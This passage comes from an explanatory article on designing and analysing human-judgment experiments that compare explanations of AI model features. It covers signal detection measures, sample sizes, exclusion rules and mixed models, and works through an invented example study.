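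In a triangle test, the same people would score about 42% and 37%, and the study would need about 1,350 trials per group. A yes–no test would need about 655 texts per group, nearly as many as the 692 texts in 346 pairs.

If the true d′ values are 1.0 and 0.8, a difference of only 0.2, the 2-AFC study needs about 1,430 trials per group. The researcher should therefore plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice, not the difference they hope to find.

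### Forty trials from one person

If everyone does 40 trials, nine people per group would give more than 346 answers. But answers from the same person aren't independent. Someone who has worked with contracts will do well on most of the pairs and someone who has never read one may do badly, so a group of nine could easily include too many of one sort.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from lasting differences between people. With m trials per person, a study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many trials as it would if all trials were independent. For 40 trials per person and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, so the 346 trials become 1,021, which requires 26 people per group.

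Even a correlation of 0.05 means that people's true scores vary with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A researcher who ignored the correlation would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 1.7, and would then find a difference between two equally good explanations about 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The table gives the number of people needed in each group.

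| Trials per person | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 66 | 97 |
| 20 | 34 | 51 | 84 |
| 40 | 26 | 43 | 77 |
| 80 | 22 | 39 | 73 |

Doubling the session from 40 to 80 trials saves only four people per group, and tired participants may cancel even that benefit.

The value of ρ is hard to know in advance. In the line-graph experiment by Baer and colleagues, the spread of people's scores implies a ρ of about 0.01 in the group with the worst explanations and 0.22 in the group with fully correct ones. This makes sense because people who learn nothing all guess equally well, while scores vary more when some people grasp a good explanation and others don't. The invented study uses a ρ of 0.10, which requires 43 people per group.

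### The texts are a sample too

The researcher wants to generalize from the 40 pairs to texts in general. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) describes the same problem in lie detection research, where ignoring it is called the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. People detect lies with an average accuracy of 54%, and some researchers attribute even this small advantage over guessing to a few people who lie badly. A few easy pairs could make an explanation look good in the same way.

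When both groups judge the same pairs, a pair that is hard for everyone lowers both scores, so most of its effect on the comparison cancels out. A pair that suits one explanation better than the other still affects the comparison. Suppose A's advantage in d′ varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 40 pairs, this adds a standard error of 0.5/√40, or 0.08, to the measured difference, and the power falls from 80% to about 69%. With 10 pairs, the power cannot exceed about 72%, however many people take part.

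The researcher therefore writes 80 pairs and splits them into two lists of 40. Half of each group judges one list, and the other half judges the other. Allowing for the remaining variation between pairs raises the number of people needed per group from 43 to 51.

All this concerns a single feature. Showing that one *method* of writing explanations is better than another takes many features, and the number of features matters more than the number of trials on each. A pilot study for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* collected judgments on 80 units of an image network and simulated smaller designs by drawing subsets of the data. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.014 when the design kept all the data for 30 units, and 0.028 when it kept all 80 units but only three trials on one image for each.

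With 60 units, the standard deviation was only 0.006, but this understates the error because the 60 units came from the same 80 that supplied the reference score, so the two scores were bound to agree. The spread in the smaller subsets suggests that 60 features drawn from thousands would give a standard error of about 0.013.

### Lapses and exclusions

People who take part online sometimes click without reading. If a share λ of the answers are pure guesses, the expected score in 2-AFC is

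p(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × Φ(d′/√2)

If 10% of trials are lapses, the expected scores fall from 76% and 66% to 73% and 65%, and the study needs about 446 independent trials per group instead of 346. Lapses also look like poor understanding because they lower the apparent d′. A d′ of 1 drops to 0.88 and a d′ of 3 drops to 2.1, so the highest scores fall the most.

Studies usually exclude inattentive participants. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* set three rules in advance: participants had to pass at least four of six practice trials, answer all four attention checks correctly, and finish within three standard deviations of the average time. Of about 440 people, 377 met all three.

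Excluding people who fail the practice trials would be risky in a comparison of explanations. If B is confusing, more of its readers will fail, and those who remain will be the ones who found it easiest, which would make B look better than it is. Attention checks should not depend on the explanation. In the invented study, each check is a pair of texts, one of which reads "Choose this text".

Requiring a perfect score on a few checks also removes too many careful people. Someone who lapses on 10% of trials gets a 2-AFC check wrong 5% of the time, and so fails at least one of four checks 19% of the time. Someone who always guesses still passes all four 6% of the time. Requiring seven correct out of eight keeps 94% of the people with occasional lapses and only 3.5% of the guessers.

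Food companies sometimes choose tasters for their ability. Castura, Ennis and Christensen (2014), in *Replicated tetrad simulations for sensitivity quantification and panelist selection*, simulated more than 18,600 panels to study how this affects the tetrad test. Selection makes sense for a company that wants a sensitive panel, but a study that kept only the best readers would not measure whether ordinary readers understand an explanation.

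If the invented study loses people at the same rate as *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, it has to recruit 60 per group to keep 51.

### Fixing the plan in advance

The researcher *preregisters* the study by publishing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan gives the number of people, the exclusion rules, the statistical model, and the comparison that will decide the result, which is A's d′ minus B's. It also sets 0.2 as the smallest advantage that would matter.

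Mixed models with many terms sometimes fail to converge, so the plan should list the terms the researcher will drop, in order. It should also include a second analysis of everyone who started the test trials, including those who failed the attention checks. If A does better only after the exclusions, the rules may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

### The beta-binomial model

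According to Christensen, it is hardly ever plausible that everyone has the same probability of telling two items apart. The *beta-binomial model* assumes that each person has their own probability of a correct answer and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The `betabin` function in the sensR software estimates the average, μ, and a measure of spread, γ. In the standard version of the model, γ is the intraclass correlation, so a value of 0 would mean that everyone is equally good at the task.

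A chance-corrected version applies the curve to the probability of knowing the answer, so nobody's true score can be below the guessing level. This can be a mistake in a study of explanations, because readers of a misleading explanation may be consistently wrong. The standard version can describe such people. In example data from the manual by Christensen and Brockhoff, eighteen people did duo–trio trials and got 84 of 166 right, or 51%, which looks like guessing. But three of them got nine out of ten right, one got all ten wrong, and another got all nine of their trials wrong. A guesser would miss ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

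In the invented study, 52 people in group A and 51 in group B pass the attention checks. Group A gets 72% of its trials right and group B gets 65%, with a γ of 0.07 in each. The beta-binomial model accounts for differences between people but has no term for the pairs of texts.

### The probit mixed model

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates average effects together with how much those effects vary, here between people and between pairs. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, uses one for speed dating, where each person judges several partners and several people judge each partner. The explanation study has the same crossed structure, with texts in place of partners. For person *i* and pair *j*, the model is

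Φ⁻¹[P(left)] = b + lᵢ + s × (β₀ + β₁A + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼA)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the same function as z, and the other symbols mean the following:

- s is 1 if the correct text is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.
- A is 1 for people who read explanation A and 0 for people who read B.
- b is the average preference for the left, and lᵢ is how far person *i* departs from it.
- β₀ is the average sensitivity with explanation B, and β₁ is A's advantage.
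- uᵢ is the person's ability, and vⱼ is how easy the pair is.
- wⱼ is how much more than average the pair favours explanation A.

The terms with subscripts follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the software estimates their standard deviations. In R, the command is `glmer(left ~ side + side:A + (1 + side | person) + (0 + side + side:A | pair), data = d, family = binomial("probit"))`, where `side` is s.

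Multiplying the terms inside the brackets by √2 puts them on the d′ scale. *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing* (Linander, 2018) makes the same conversion for people who compare skin creams.

Linander also shows that ignoring differences between people can hide a real difference between products when everyone judges every product. In one simulation with small differences between products and large differences between people, 25 people compared each of eight products with a control twice. A model with a term for people detected the product differences 57% of the time, compared with 12% for a model without it. In the invented study, where each person sees one explanation, leaving out that term leads to false positives instead.

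The older approach is to calculate d′ for each person and then compare the groups with a t-test. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* uses three simulation studies to argue against this and recommends mixed models. One advantage of mixed models is that a perfect score needs no correction. Zloteanu and Vuorre explain that the model also uses everyone else's data to estimate each person's value, which pulls extreme values towards the average.

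### Reading the output

The invented data give these estimates.

| Term | Estimate | Standard error | On the scale of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, preference for the left | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| β₀, sensitivity with B | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| β₁, advantage of A | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of l | 0.30 | – | – |
| Standard deviation of u | 0.42 | – | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation of v | 0.28 | – | 0.40 |
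| Standard deviation of w | 0.35 | – | 0.49 |

A typical reader has a d′ of 1.02 with explanation A and 0.64 with explanation B. The difference is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.66 (p = 0.007). So people understand the feature better from A. But the interval includes values below 0.2, so the researcher can't rule out that the advantage is too small to matter.

Treating all 4,120 answers as independent would have given a p-value of about one in a million. The researcher would have reached the same conclusion about which explanation is better, but with far too much confidence.

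The standard deviation of u measures how much readers differ in ability. If ability follows a normal curve, about one in seven readers of B has a d′ of zero or less, compared with about one in 24 readers of A. B's average of 0.64 therefore includes many readers whom the explanation didn't help at all.

The standard deviation of w is larger than A's average advantage, so B works better on about 22% of pairs. These pairs are worth reading to find out why. If most of them contain news reports about trials, the word "legal" is misleading people, and the researcher could write a third explanation that excludes such reports.

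Converting the raw scores of 72% and 65% directly to d′ gives 0.82 and 0.54. These figures are lower because averaging over people and pairs of differing difficulty pulls the percentages towards 50%. Castura and colleagues found that such pooled estimates did about as well as estimates that allow for differences between individuals, but the people in their simulated panels differed little. A report on the invented study should give both kinds of estimate and label each. It should also give the number of "left" answers for each position of the correct text, so that other researchers can recalculate d′, and the number of people excluded from each group.

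### Do the formats agree?

The invented study can't show whether people would also have done better with A in another format. To find out, a researcher would have people judge the same explanations in yes–no, 2-AFC, odd-one-out and rating tasks, then compare the values of d′. Frijters made this kind of comparison with smells, but nobody appears to have published one on explanations of AI models.

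*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. It compares four methods that explain a text classifier through concepts, such as a group of passages about the same topic. People tried to pick out which of four texts didn't belong, predicted the classifier's output using an explanation, and rated the concepts. The table gives the share of correct answers on the first two tasks, for the two collections of texts on which people did both.

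| Method | Beer reviews, intruder | Beer reviews, prediction | News, intruder | News, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 75% | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Cockatiel | 63% | 97% | 77% | 83% |
| ProtoTEx | 50% | 95% | 75% | 78% |
| Concept-Shap | 48% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| No explanation | – | 81% | – | 71% |

The methods ranked in the same order on both scored tasks, apart from one tie. The percentages with explanations are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each is based on about 60 judgments, so many of the gaps between neighbouring methods could be due to chance. People also favoured ECO-Concept, Sun and colleagues' own method, in their ratings, but they usually rated ProtoTEx lowest. On the beer reviews, people were least accurate but most confident when they had no explanation.

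*Capability ≠ Interpretability* found similar agreement between two tasks, clicking on the place where a feature is active and describing the feature in words. Average scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.84 across six networks, and the researchers suggest that either task may be enough on its own. But with only six networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98.

Neither study calculated d′. Two formats can rank explanations identically but lead to different conclusions about whether people understand any of them well, a question that a test of d′ would settle.

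### A head-to-head design

A direct test needs eight groups, one for each combination of the four formats and the two explanations. All the groups judge texts from the same collection, with the explanation on the screen. In the odd-one-out task, half of the sets contain one activating text and two non-activating texts, and the other half contain two activating texts and one non-activating text. In the rating task, people rate from 1 to 6 how well each text fits the explanation, which gives an ROC curve and a d′. At the end, everyone rates how clear the explanation was. This rating has no d′, but the researcher can check whether the explanation rated clearer is also the one with the higher d′ in the judgment tasks.

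One regression can analyze both yes–no and 2-AFC trials. In yes–no trials, the researcher sets x to ½ for texts that activate the feature and −½ for the rest. In 2-AFC trials, x is 1/√2 when the correct text is on the left and −1/√2 when it is on the right. The probability of answering "yes" or "left" is Φ(a + x × d′), with a separate a for each format. The coefficient of x is d′ in both formats, and the researcher can test whether d′ differs between them by adding an interaction between x and the format. Samara instead codes the two kinds of item as 0 and 1. The slope, β, is still d′, but the criterion becomes −(α + β/2), where α is the intercept.

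The odd-one-out task needs its own psychometric function. Linander describes a test of whether several values of d′ are equal. It compares how well one shared d′ fits the data with how well a separate d′ for each study fits them. The test covers 2-AFC, 3-AFC, triangle, duo–trio and tetrad trials and is available in sensR as `dprime_compare`.

An older test divides each deviation from the average by its standard error, which is undefined when a triangle score is at or below the guessing level. The new test is also more powerful. In simulations with 30 trials in each of four formats and true values from 1.1 to 2.9, it detected the disagreement 70% of the time, compared with 24% for the older test. However, the new test assumes that answers are independent, and it doesn't cover yes–no trials or ratings.

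With large groups and scores well above guessing, the older test is good enough, and it can use standard errors that allow for people and texts. If d̄ is the average of the d′ values, weighted by 1/SE², the statistic is

χ² = Σ (d′ − d̄)² / SE²

Suppose the results for explanation A are as follows.

| Format | d′ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes–no | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 2-AFC | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Triangle | 1.40 | 0.20 |
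| Rating of fit | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.09, and χ² is 2.9 with three degrees of freedom (p = 0.41), so the formats don't differ significantly. But this doesn't show that they agree, since the triangle value is 0.38 above the 2-AFC value, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.08 to 0.84.

If the triangle value really is higher, the most likely reason is that people looked for the text that best or worst fitted the explanation instead of comparing distances. The researcher should calculate d′ under both rules and ask people afterwards how they chose.

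To have 80% power to show that the triangle test and 2-AFC agree to within 0.3, a study would need about 1,300 independent trials in each format if both true values are 1. With 40 trials per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it would need about 96 people per format for each explanation.
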